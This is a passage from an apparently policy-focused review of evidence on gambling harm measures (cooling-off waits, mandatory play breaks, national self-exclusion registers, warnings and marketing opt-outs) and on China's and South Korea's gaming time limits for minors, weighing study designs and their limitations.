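A wait offers less protection if the request goes through automatically at the end. BetStop's operator removes the person from the register after the seven days unless they withdraw the application, so a request they made on impulse may take effect just as the next urge arrives. Asking them to confirm the request at the end of the wait would stop it from taking effect automatically. Some urges also last longer than the wait. In the Paf trial, many customers loosened their new limits despite having to wait. The trial did not vary the wait, so it is unclear how many more would have done so without one.

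### Breaks imposed during play

The argument for forced breaks during a session is that gamblers can dissociate, entering a trance-like state in which they lose track of time and money. A break might end the trance and give them a chance to reconsider. But some psychologists argue that interrupting a habitual action creates an unpleasant tension that drives people to complete it. If so, a break could make gamblers more eager to continue.

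Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2015), in *Breaks in Play*, tested the effect of breaks on craving with 141 university students. Each student played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, with a cash prize for the two highest scorers. The researchers randomly assigned students either to continue after a short questionnaire or to read about Leonardo da Vinci for three or eight minutes before continuing. Average craving to play on was higher after the eight-minute break (38.8 on a 100-point scale) than after the three-minute break (30.1). The published average for the group without a break, 2.41, is probably a misprint for about 20, because the researchers' regression shows an average rise of 9.2 points from each group to the next.

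Irritation at the interruption statistically accounted for about 60 percent of this effect. However, after another 15 minutes of play, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted to continue. The students were not risking their own money, and 15 minutes may be too short to induce a trance. In another laboratory study, Parke and colleagues tested 74 regular players of gambling machines. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that a three-minute break slowed their betting during losing runs.

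Game companies use breaks to make money. Blaszczynski and colleagues point out that the mobile game *Candy Crush* suspends play for several minutes when players run out of lives, and sells more lives to those who don't want to wait.

Norsk Tipping imposes a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) used the operator's account records for 7,190 video lottery terminal players to compare sessions that the break had cut short with similar sessions that it had not. The break had no significant effect on the stakes or length of the next session.

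Longer breaks do keep people away for longer. In spring 2020, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, randomly assigned 21,129 online players at Norsk Tipping to breaks of different lengths. The players went through 156,989 breaks in five weeks. The researchers measured how long people stayed away after they were free to return:

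| Length of break | Median extra time away | Extra time away after the longest quarter of breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes or more |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes or more |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes or more |

Players with longer breaks came back later, and the length of the break made no clear difference to how much they bet. If longer breaks had increased craving, players might have come back sooner or bet more. In every group, the median player bet about a fifth less in the hour after a break than in the hour before, probably because breaks tend to interrupt unusually intense sessions. The study did not measure craving, so it doesn't directly contradict the laboratory finding, but it gives little reason to fear that breaks make real gamblers bet more.

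Blaszczynski and colleagues had recommended combining breaks with warnings or personal information. In the Norwegian experiment, telling players how much they had bet, won and lost that day did not lengthen their time away, but a logout button lengthened it by about 24 percent.

The effect of the longer breaks mostly disappeared when the 90-second break returned. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same experiment in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, using 12,510 players with records from before it began. After the experiment, only players who had had more than nine 15-minute breaks still stayed away significantly longer, by 60 to 66 percent. During the experiment, 15-minute breaks had increased the time away by 1,863 percent among players who usually returned quickly, but their median beforehand was about ten seconds, so this amounts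 to roughly three minutes.

An hour-long break appears to have a stronger effect on the same day. In August 2021, the online casino operator SkillOnNet began blocking British customers for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compares the 27 days before and after the change. Among customers who made a tenth deposit, the share who made no more that day rose from 27 to 68 percent. Part of the rise is automatic, because anyone who made a tenth deposit after 11 p.m. could not make another before midnight. The next day, 59 percent deposited again, compared with 58 percent before the change, and slightly more placed bets. Customers could have spent the hour on another company's site, which the data do not cover.

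Breaks of 15 minutes or more therefore interrupt long sessions, but neither the Norwegian experiment nor the British comparison shows that players lose less over a month. Participants in a German focus group study, *'Out of sight, out of mind'*, were also sceptical of short breaks. One said that people use their site's five-minute break to go to the toilet or get something to eat. Another praised a button that lets gamblers ban themselves for 24 hours, comparing it to an emergency brake.

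### National self-exclusion registers

Excluding yourself from one gambling site does little good if you can open an account at another in minutes. With a national register, a single application excludes you from all licensed operators. In Australia, betting companies send their customers' details to the register to be checked. If a customer is on it, the company must close their account, refuse their bets and stop sending them marketing.

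Many people choose long exclusions. More than half of those on Britain's register, GAMSTOP, have chosen five years, and a quarter have chosen the minimum of six months. In Australia, 38 percent of the 65,430 people who had registered by June 2026 chose a lifetime ban, according to *BetStop* statistics from the communications regulator, ACMA. Enrolment in Sweden's register, Spelpaus, fell by 0.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Swedish gambling market sees 5.1% growth*, from the trade outlet SoloAzar.

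| Register | Licensed gambling it covers | Length of exclusion | People on it in mid-2026 | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMSTOP (Britain, 2018) | Online | Six months, one year, or five years with or without automatic renewal | 614,738 | Gamstop |
| BetStop (Australia, 2023) | Online and telephone betting | Three months to a lifetime | 40,160 | ACMA |
| Spelpaus (Sweden, 2019) | Online and much land-based gambling | One, three or six months, or open-ended with exit possible after a year | Just under 138,000 | SoloAzar |

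These numbers show considerable demand for a strong commitment device, and they might be higher if more people knew about BetStop. Eccles cites research finding that only a third of Australians who had bet in the past year were aware of it.

### Do people on a register gamble less?

People who exclude themselves usually say it helped. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level*, a review of earlier reviews, found agreement that self-excluders generally benefit in areas such as mood, family relations and work. The effect on gambling itself was inconsistent, and the review reached no firm conclusion about effectiveness. In *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, a Swedish interview study, some people had used Spelpaus, the national self-exclusion register, to prove to those close to them that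 they were willing to quit, which a register can do even if it is easy to evade.

Selection bias makes it difficult to judge a self-exclusion register by comparing people's gambling before and after they join. People tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst. Suppose a man loses £200 in a typical month, loses £800 in March and excludes himself in April. If he then returns to losing £200 a month on sites outside the register, his losses have fallen by 75 percent since March, but the register didn't cause the fall. People who sign up have also decided to change, and some would have cut down without a register.

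Comparing self-excluders with similar gamblers who did not exclude themselves helps with the first problem. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* did this with seven years of account data from one website. Self-exclusion was followed by a lasting reduction in gambling relative to the comparison group, but among the heaviest players this was true only of time spent, not money. Heavy players who had not excluded themselves also cut down, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of self-exclusion. Matching players on their past gambling still doesn't account for whether they had already decided to stop.

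The same caution applies to some of the evidence in Eccles's review. People who register with BetStop can name a support person, who is notified if they try to cancel their self-exclusion. Among current users, 70 percent of those with a support person have chosen a lifetime ban, compared with 56 percent of those without one. A support person may strengthen someone's resolve, but people already determined to quit are also more likely to name one.

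### Ways around a register

The largest gap is gambling that the register does not cover. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year, 135 of whom had used Spelpaus. Of those 135, 49 percent had gambled while excluded, compared with 38 percent in a 2020 survey of more frequent online gamblers. Online casinos were by far the most common choice, but 43 percent of those who said what they had played mentioned lotteries. Spelpaus doesn't cover lottery tickets bought in a grocery shop, so some of this gambling may have been quite harmless.

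Unlicensed sites are a more serious problem. *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), a survey by Sweden's gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen, found that current or past registration with Spelpaus was among the main reasons people gave for gambling outside the licensed market. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, a study of patients at a Swedish clinic, found that those who gambled despite Spelpaus mostly used unregistered sites and more often had other psychiatric conditions. The register may therefore work least well for people with the most severe difficulties. In Britain, GAMSTOP's operator has estimated that about 8 percent of registered people have used unlicensed platforms, according to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*. This figure isn't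 comparable with the Swedish 49 percent, which includes every kind of gambling.

Licensed companies can also fail to recognise an excluded customer. Eccles describes an Australian on BetStop who lost more than 70,000 Australian dollars after opening an account with a different first name, email address and phone number. Other excluded customers bet through a friend's or relative's account. Sometimes the company is at fault. The Straight's *Bookie warned over BetStop breach as self-exclusion numbers grow* reports that the regulator fined the betting company Tabcorp 112,680 dollars for breaching BetStop rules.

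A self-exclusion register can be useful even if people can get around it. Finding an unlicensed site or borrowing an account takes effort, which may deter some people. The register cannot stop someone who is determined to gamble, so its protection still depends partly on the person's own resolve.

### Consent and the later self

Of the three measures, only the forced break is imposed without the person's consent. Customers who set an opt-in limit accept the waiting period that comes with it, provided the site tells them about it, and people who join a self-exclusion register choose both the ban and its length. Players can't dismiss a forced break, unlike the break reminders that some laws require in companion chatbots. A forced break is therefore coercive, though a 15-minute break from slot machines is a small imposition.

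The measures differ less on the other questions. A customer can undo a limit after a short wait, while leaving a self-exclusion register may take months or years. The purpose of all three measures is usually disclosed, but one version of the Norwegian break hid the countdown, which lengthened players' time away by 66 percent and left them unsure when they could return. A break serves a goal the player endorses if they meant to stop half an hour ago, but probably not if they are enjoying a long evening. About 97 percent of the Norwegian players were still active after the experiment, so they tolerated the breaks but may not have wanted them.

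A person consents to self-exclusion at the start but may not endorse it later. A man might join a register for five years with no early exit. By the third year, he has paid off his debts and, after months of thought, wants to bet £5 on a horse race with friends. In Frankfurt's terms, he wants to bet and also wants to act on that desire. No one objects to the bet now, and it is not obvious why his earlier decision should override his current one.

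As with Ulysses, the best reply is that he consented to exactly this situation. People often feel sincere in the middle of a craving, and a company can't tell from a request on a website whether someone is craving or has made a considered decision. An exclusion that ended whenever someone sincerely asked would fail when they most needed it. The man also knew when the ban would end and could have chosen a shorter one. He gave up licensed gambling for five years, which is very different from the slavery contract that Mill rejected.

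This reply is convincing for a ban of a few months, but less so for one of many years, especially if the person was upset when they chose it. During the 2026 World Cup, GAMSTOP registrations typically fell while England were playing and often rose sharply on the next working day. Some of the people who registered then were probably thinking more clearly than during the match, while others may have been reacting to a bad loss. A short first term that people can extend at any time would protect both groups without requiring them to commit to five years at the start. Its weakness is that when the term expires, a person has to renew it or face temptation again. Automatic renewal, which GAMSTOP offers with its five-year term, would address this if it were also available for shorter terms.

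BetStop's early exit is another compromise, because it lets people cancel their exclusion but tests whether they have thought the decision through. About 2 percent of users have cancelled early. The operator told Eccles that this was more than it had expected and that people with longer exclusions were more likely to cancel, which suggests that some had chosen too long a period. Campaigners against gambling harm think the exit is too easy, particularly since 2024, when people could first complete the statutory declaration online. Eccles recommends considering stronger evidence that the person has seen a professional, and ending an exemption that lets people who have registered before leave without serving the three-month minimum.

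Some in the industry proposed offering only irrevocable lifetime bans. Eccles rejects this because it could deter people from registering. Such bans would also be the form of self-exclusion most open to the objection about the later self, since the person could never reconsider.

People also need protection when an exclusion ends. Eccles reports that one company emailed gambling promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their exclusions ended. He recommends that companies send marketing only to those former registrants who ask for it unprompted. In August 2026, the Australian Government announced a narrower rule that bans companies from marketing inducements directly to people for three months after they leave BetStop. Both rules restrict the company and leave the former registrant free to bet, so the objection about binding a later self does not apply.

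## Warnings and marketing messages sent to gamblers

Gambling companies email, text and phone their customers to offer free bets and remind them of coming matches, and many also send warnings. Regulators can therefore change the messages gamblers receive by adding warnings or by cutting back solicitations, which invite customers to bet.

Warnings take three main forms. A static sign, such as a slogan on a poster or at the foot of a web page, stays in one place. A pop-up interrupts play until the player dismisses it or it times out. Personalised feedback tells people about their own gambling and sometimes compares it with other customers'. Dismissible pop-ups are usage reminders, like TikTok's time prompts and the break reminders that some laws require companion chatbots to show.

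### Signs and pop-ups

According to *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting*, many studies have found that gamblers largely ignore generic slogans on signs in venues. Participants in the German focus groups (*'Out of sight, out of mind'*) found protection notices small and inconspicuous, and remembered them only vaguely. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people recalled pop-ups better than static messages, both immediately and two weeks later.

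The best evidence on whether pop-ups stop real play comes from a 2014 study by Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths of an online slots operator that introduced one in 2011. After 1,000 consecutive games, or about an hour's play, the operator told players how many games they had played and asked whether they wanted to continue. The study compared sessions from before and after the change. Of the sessions that reached 1,000 games, 5 of 4,220 ended exactly there without the message (0.1 percent), compared with 45 of 4,205 with it (1.1 percent). That is nine times as many, but players still continued in about 99 percent of the sessions where the message appeared.

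In September 2013 the operator switched to a longer message. It added that few people play more than 1,000 games, that the chance of winning does not rise as a session goes on, and that taking a break often helps. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, compared 800,000 sessions before this change with 800,000 after it. The share of long sessions that ended at the message doubled, from 0.7 percent (75 of 11,232) to 1.4 percent (169 of 11,878). The study cannot show which sentence caused the increase, or whether the extra length alone did.

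Neither study assigned players at random, but the pop-up almost certainly caused these stops, because they cluster at exactly 1,000 games rather than shortly before or after. The effect may fade. The short message ended 1.1 percent of long sessions in the first study and 0.7 percent in 2013, perhaps because players had become used to it or because the mix of players had changed. Of the 71 players who stopped at the short message in 2013, 59 ignored it in at least one other session.

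### From the laboratory to real play

Laboratory studies suggest a much larger effect. Bjørseth and colleagues pooled 18 studies in a meta-analysis using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual results. They found an effect of 0.51 on behaviour, such as the amount bet, and 0.41 on thinking, such as beliefs about the odds. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.51 means that about 69 percent of people who don't see a pop-up gamble more than the average person who does.

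The pooled figure does not measure how many people stop. In the 2014 slots study, the message ended only 1 percent of long sessions, yet its effect is among the five in the meta-analysis that exceed 1. When the outcome is whether someone stops, researchers can convert the odds ratio into a comparable effect size by dividing its natural logarithm by 1.81. The odds of stopping at 1,000 games were 45 to 4,160 with the message and 5 to 4,215 without it, a ratio of about 9.1, which converts to an effect of about 1.2. A ninefold rise in the odds gives the same effect size whether the share who stop rises from 0.1 to 1 percent or from 5 to 32 percent.

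Bjørseth and colleagues found no significant difference between laboratory and natural settings. This is not very reassuring, because people gambled their own money in their usual surroundings in only two of the 18 studies, both from the slots site. The messages do lead some people to stop in real play, but only a tiny minority.

The content of a message matters as well as its setting. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment by Stewart and Wohl in which 59 students set themselves a spending limit and then played a virtual reality slot machine. About 90 percent of those who saw a pop-up reminding them of their own limit kept to it, compared with 43 percent of the others. Bjørseth and colleagues noticed that the studies with the largest effects used messages about the player's own gambling, while those with no effect tended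 to use general statements about chance.

Some warnings may increase gambling. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* calls the evidence on generic pop-ups mixed and cites one study that linked negative and self-evaluative messages to more gambling. In another study, players warned while winning made the fewest spins, but warning players while they were losing did not reduce spins or slow betting.

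Researchers are still trying to make laboratory gambling more realistic. The trial protocol *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions* describes a plan to recruit 80 people to gamble in a laboratory built to look like a bar and to mislead them into thinking their own money is at stake.

Larger trials with real customers have been discouraging. In 2020 the bookmaker Betfred randomly assigned 43,346 online customers to receive a safer-gambling email, a text, an in-account message or nothing. *Safer Gambling Messaging Project evaluation (phase II)* (Jacob, Larkin and Lawrence) found no effect on deposits or playing time in this trial or the project's others. It also found that safer-gambling messages can work as marketing. One operator's safer-gambling posts on Instagram and Facebook drew more engagement than any of its other recent posts there.

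### Calling the biggest spenders

Among warnings, personal contact with heavy gamblers has produced the strongest results. Since 2015 Norsk Tipping has phoned and written to high spenders to encourage them to reflect on their gambling. Jonsson and colleagues tested the calls and letters with 1,003 matched trios of customers from the top 0.5 percent by annual spending. They randomly assigned one member of each trio to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact.

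The researchers measured theoretical loss, which is what a customer's bets would cost on average given the house advantage. Someone who stakes £1,000 on games with a 5 percent house advantage has a theoretical loss of £50, whether they win or lose. This removes most of the effect of luck from the comparison.

| Fall in theoretical loss | Phone call | Letter | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 weeks | 29% | 15% | 3% |
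| Over 12 months | 30% | 13% | 7% |

The phone call's advantage over no contact shrank only slightly, from 26 percentage points at 12 weeks (*The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*) to 23 at 12 months (*Reaching Out to Big Losers*). The letter's advantage halved over the same period, from 12 points to 6. Customers who got a call were also more likely to lower their loss limits.

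The published graph of these results covers only the 596 trios in which contact went as planned. People who take such a call may be readier to change than those who don't, so the effect of trying to phone everyone could be smaller than the graph shows. A call also differs from a pop-up in more than content, because the caller can answer questions and help the customer set a limit during the conversation.

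### Messages from a bank

In January 2026 the Behavioural Insights Team published a trial of warnings sent by a bank. It involved 9,701 Danske Bank customers in the UK who had lost more than £150 to gambling, after winnings, within four weeks. In November 2024 the bank sent a third of them an app message about its free tools for managing gambling spending. It asked another third, in a different message, how much they thought they spent on gambling each month, and sent the rest nothing. Both messages included instructions for setting a spending limit or blocking gambling payments.

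Over the next 11 weeks, weekly gambling deposits were 1.2 percent lower among customers who got the first message than among those who got none, and 3.0 percent lower among those who got the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could easily be due to chance.

The messages may still have had an effect. The plausible effects of the first message range from a 9.2 percent fall in deposits to a 6.9 percent rise, and those of the second from a 9.9 percent fall to a 3.9 percent rise. These ranges are wide partly because the top 5 percent of depositors made 32 percent of all deposits, so a change in their habits can hide a small effect on everyone else. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as many customers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall of 3 percent.

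The bank's procedures also made it harder to act on the messages. About 64 percent of customers opened their message, but they had to write to or phone staff to set up a tool. Only 57 people in the whole trial did so, including some who had received no message. Even if all 57 were average gamblers who stopped completely, total deposits would have fallen by only 0.6 percent. A message with a button that sets a limit immediately might work better.

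Deposits, net losses and tool use all moved in the hoped-for direction, which the Behavioural Insights Team finds somewhat encouraging, but this is weak evidence that the messages work. Deposits and net losses mostly measure the same money, and both messages were compared with the same group, so both would look effective if that group happened to gamble unusually heavily. The trial does make it unlikely that a single message of this kind cuts average deposits by much more than a tenth.

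### Turning off the offers

Direct marketing means emails, texts, app notifications and phone calls from companies to individual customers. Gambling Research Australia (2024) analysed 4,020 survey observations and found that bettors placed more bets, spent more and suffered more harm with each additional message they received. But companies may send the most messages to people who already bet the most, so this does not show that the messages caused the betting.

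An experiment from the same project addressed that problem. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) followed 227 regular sports and race bettors for 14 days in August 2023. All had said they were willing to opt out of direct marketing. One group of 96 opted out with every betting company where they had an account and sent proof, while the other 131 kept receiving messages. Every 48 hours, both groups reported their betting and any harms, such as feeling distressed about it.

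| Average per person | Marketing continued | Opted out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Spending over two weeks (Australian dollars) | 185.50 | 113.40 | 39% less |
| Harms per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

All three differences were statistically significant. Both groups bet most at weekends, so opting out seems to have changed how much people bet but not when they bet.

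The most serious weakness is that the researchers excluded 151 people who were assigned to opt out but sent no proof that they had. The 96 who remained had contacted every company and documented it, so they may have been better organised or keener to cut down than the comparison group, which had no such task. If the 151 spent an average of about $231 over the two weeks, roughly twice as much as the 96, then everyone assigned to opt out would have spent the same on average as the comparison group, and the experiment would be consistent with no effect. The two groups had similar ages and problem gambling scores, which makes such a large gap between the 151 and the 96 less likely but does not rule it out.

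The study also has more common limitations. Participants reported their own betting and knew whether they had opted out. Being asked to opt out may have prompted some to take a break. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance or measure other kinds of gambling. The gap in the number of bets narrowed during the fortnight, so the effect might not last. However, people who had opted out probably still received some marketing, which would make the measured effect too small.

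### Pressure and choice

Opting out of marketing removes some of the temptation to gamble while leaving every bet available, whereas a warning leaves the gambler to resist the temptation. A man trying to quit has to overcome the urge again each time he is sent a free bet that expires that night. If he has opted out, he may not think of betting that evening, but he can still open the app if he wants to. An opt-out therefore helps Frankfurt's unwilling addict without restricting anyone who is content to gamble.

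Customers who opt out, however, lose offers that may be worth money. Rockloff and colleagues accept that some bettors use promotions deliberately to get better value, and list options that would preserve that choice, including requiring consent before any marketing and capping the number of messages. In a University of Bristol press release, Rockloff goes further, saying the findings strengthen the case for tighter regulation and "potentially a complete ban". But the experiment included only people willing to give up the offers, so it supports an easy opt-out better than a ban that would also affect people who want them.

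Warnings arguably respect autonomy in a different way, by informing people. Bjørseth and colleagues describe the Reno Model, an influential approach to gambling policy that leaves the final decision to the gambler and favours the least intrusive measures. On this view, a player who learns that he has played 1,000 games and carries on has made a better-informed choice, so the fact that 99 percent continue does not show that the message failed. This argument is convincing for someone who reads the message and thinks about it, but less convincing for someone in a trance who dismisses it by reflex.

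Critics of the Reno Model prefer a public health approach, which changes the conditions in which people gamble as well as informing them. A marketing opt-out should appeal to both supporters and critics of the model, since gamblers choose it themselves and it changes what marketing they receive. But opting out takes effort. The 151 people excluded from the Australian experiment had agreed to opt out, but did not show that they had done so with every company. Some may not have bothered to send proof, but others were probably put off by having to deal with each company separately.

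Turning marketing off by default, or creating a single opt-out register, would remove most of the work of opting out. According to the Gambling Commission's *Direct marketing preferences*, British operators have had to let customers choose what marketing they receive since 1 May 2025. Customers choose separately for each product, such as betting or bingo, and each channel, such as email or text, with every option off by default. AdNews' *Gambling advertising laws tightened further* (2026) reports that an Australian bill introduced in August would ban companies from marketing inducements directly to new customers for 14 days, and indefinitely to anyone identified as at risk of harm. The government also promised a register for opting out of online betting advertisements across different services.

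Rules on direct marketing may not reach unlicensed companies. State-regulated operators in Norway face strict limits on direct marketing, but participants in the Norwegian study *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder* mainly received marketing from online companies outside the country.

### Which works better?

The 39 percent fall in spending in the Australian experiment is not comparable with the bank's 1.2 and 3.0 percent. The bank sent one message to customers who had not asked for help, while the Australian volunteers stopped most marketing for two weeks. The bank trial also counted everyone who was sent a message, including about a third who never opened it, whereas the Australian analysis left out 151 people who did not prove that they had opted out. If those people had spent as much as the comparison group, the fall across everyone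 assigned to opt out would have been about 15 percent.

The bank trial is more reliable because it was much larger, used account records and kept nearly everyone in their assigned group. Its size helps rule out a large average effect from one message, but the trial provides no evidence about repeated or personal warnings. The Australian experiment offers tentative evidence that less marketing can substantially reduce betting among people who want less of it. To find out which measure works better, researchers would need to assign similar customers at random to a warning, no marketing, both or neither, and follow all of them through bank records whether or not they complied.

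Regulators do not need to wait for that trial before making it easy to opt out of offers. Wanting fewer offers is a good reason to refuse them, even if the effect on losses is much smaller than 39 percent.

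## Time limits imposed on minors in games and social media

Governments restrict children's gaming and social media use far more tightly than they restrict adult gambling. China allows people under 18 an hour of online gaming on three evenings a week. South Korea blocked under-16s from online games after midnight for ten years, and Australia has barred them from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Children cannot opt out of any of these limits, and parents usually can't opt out for them.

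### China's game rules

China's first system, from 2007, required online games to cut the in-game rewards of minors who played for long stretches. This made it less worthwhile to continue but did not prevent it. The first cap on playing time, in November 2019, limited under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. According to the Cato Institute's *Video Games*, it also banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In August 2021 the regulator cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The legal maximum in an ordinary week therefore fell from ten and a half hours to three.

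Companies may not serve minors in any form outside those hours and must verify players' real names, as the World Economic Forum's *What are the new video gaming restrictions for young people in China?* (2021) explains. The economist Zhejian Wang describes the checks in a draft of *Restricting Video Games in China*. Every player, adult or child, registers with an official identity document. When a minor's time is up, the game logs them out and blocks logins until the next permitted session. Guest accounts give only limited access. The rule doesn't cover offline games.

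The simplest way round the checks is to use an adult's identity. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, surveyed 430 pupils who had played for at least two hours a day before the 2021 rule. Three months after it took effect, 14 percent said they got round it with a family member's identity and 3 percent said they rented someone else's account. These figures may be too low, because teachers told the pupils about the survey and some may not have wanted to admit breaking the rule. Wang cites other reports suggesting that about a third of minors used a parent's account. Some companies have added facial recognition at login and during play, but a willing parent can still help a child get past it.

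### Did children play less?

The largest study of China's playtime limits found no fall in heavy gaming. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed over seven billion hours of play in games that use software from the American company Unity. They defined heavy play as an average of more than four hours a day, six days a week. Shen, in *Researchers question the effectiveness of China's game time restrictions for minors*, reports that 0.77 percent of accounts met this definition in the three months before the 2019 rule and 0.88 percent did afterwards. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a twofold change as meaningful, so they don't treat the rise as a real increase. They also found no meaningful reduction after the 2021 rule.

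The main limitation is that the data include adults and don't record anyone's age. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players, and the rule had stopped all of them while adults played as before, the share of heavy accounts would have fallen from 0.77 to about 0.62 percent. The share rose instead, so an effect that large is unlikely unless adults started playing more at the same time. But a smaller fall in heavy play among minors could easily have gone unnoticed.

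The data also cover only one part of the industry. *No Evidence of Reduction in Heavy Gaming Following Chinese Playtime Mandates* (Zendle and Drachen, 2023) suggests that China's many small and medium-sized developers may have complied unevenly. If so, play could have fallen in the biggest companies' games without falling everywhere.

Studies that do record age show a clearer fall. Wang (2026), in the published version of the paper, used a national survey to compare changes in minors' habits after the 2021 rule with changes in those of slightly older people. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups equally. For example, if minors' daily time online fell by 70 minutes and that of 18- and 19-year-olds fell by 20, the estimated effect of the rule would be a 50-minute reduction.

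The published paper reports sharp falls in both gaming and internet use. In the draft, Wang estimates that high school students under 18 spent about 56 fewer minutes online a day, compared with an average of 259 minutes before the rule. The share who played games at all fell by about 10 percentage points from 58 percent, and the share who played daily fell by 8 or 9 points from 24 percent. The drop in time online was larger in households of up to four people and not statistically significant in bigger ones, perhaps because children in bigger households have more adult accounts to borrow.

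These estimates are also limited because the students reported their own use and both survey rounds took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The rule may also have affected the comparison group, since 18-year-olds in boarding schools played less after it, possibly because their younger classmates were no longer online. That would make the estimated effect too small.

Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 pupils with a mean age of nearly 11 and found that average play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. About 94 percent of the pupils said they complied with the rule. However, 44 minutes a day is more than five hours a week, well above the legal limit of three. Some of that time may have been spent on offline games, but some pupils may also have broken the rule without saying so.

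### Where the time went

The Chinese government hoped that children would make better use of the time they had spent on games. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) reports that the main industry association declared underage gaming addiction "basically resolved" a year after the 2021 rule, although teenagers were not studying more. Wang likewise found no detectable improvement in school performance, no clear increase in study time, no clear gains in physical health, and some signs of lower mental wellbeing.

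Wang also looked at a mock university entrance exam that 19,203 final-year students in one city took in January 2022. Students who had turned 18 during the autumn had spent part of the term free of the limit, so if gaming hurts exam results, those with more unrestricted days should have scored lower. Wang found no robust effect overall. In the draft, scores declined modestly after 18 only among students on the academic track and in places with high internet coverage. The limit may have helped those students, but a result found only in some subgroups could be due to chance.

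The evidence is mixed on whether children switched to other screens. Zhou and colleagues asked the 430 heavy gamers what they did when they wanted to play but couldn't. Fifty-nine percent said they watched short videos, 51 percent watched anime or television series, and 23 percent played games that had no time limit. Many also reported activities the government would prefer, including going out with family or friends (38 percent) and playing sport (36 percent). Wang, by contrast, found no measurable shift to short video among high school students.

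Both findings can be true. Zhou and colleagues asked about moments when a game was unavailable, and some of the pupils who named short videos would have watched them anyway. Wang's data show whether students watched short videos at all and whether they did so daily, but not for how long. A student who already watched every day and now watches for an extra half hour would count towards the 59 percent without changing Wang's result. Some gaming time probably went to video, but among older students video can't have replaced all of it, since their total time online fell by nearly an hour.

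A fall in average use is also consistent with the finding on heavy play, because Zendle and colleagues counted accounts with more than 24 hours of play a week. A 16-year-old who used to play for an hour every evening and now plays only at weekends lowers the average in a survey of students, but was never in that group. Adults who play all day keep the heavy-play figure up, as do teenagers who play heavily on a parent's account. The 2021 rule therefore seems to have reduced ordinary play among minors, but its effect on the heaviest players, who are the most likely to be dependent, remains unknown. In the survey of 430 pupils, those who had played more before the rule were more likely to break it.

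### South Korea's midnight shutdown

From November 2011, South Korea's "shutdown system" blocked under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., mainly to protect their sleep. Game companies challenged the law, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in 2014, according to Global Voices' *South Korea's late night gaming ban for kids ruled constitutional* (2014).

The law had a very small, short-lived effect on internet use. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) compared survey responses collected between 2011 and 2015, about 142,000 from pupils aged 15 or below and about 102,000 from older pupils. In 2012 the younger group's internet use fell by 3.6 minutes a day relative to the older group's. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013 and was no longer statistically significant by 2014. The law had no effect on sleep or internet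 addiction.

A second analysis, *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, used only the 2011 and 2012 surveys and found slightly more favourable results. It links the law to an extra 1.5 minutes of sleep and a 0.7 percentage point fall in the predicted probability of internet addiction, but also to a small rise in the probability of heavy internet use.

A small average effect can come from a large effect on a few people. If 6 percent of pupils had been playing for an hour after midnight and the law had stopped all of them, average use would have fallen by 3.6 minutes, which matches the 2012 estimate. But if those pupils had gone to bed instead, average sleep should have risen by about as much, and neither study found a rise that large. Some of them may have switched to mobile games or video, which the law did not cover.

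By 2021 that gap had become the government's main reason for repealing the curfew. Bahk reports in *Korea to lift game curfew for children* that ministries cited the growth of mobile games and children's preference for video and social media. They also said that a unilateral state limit could infringe children's right to self-determination.

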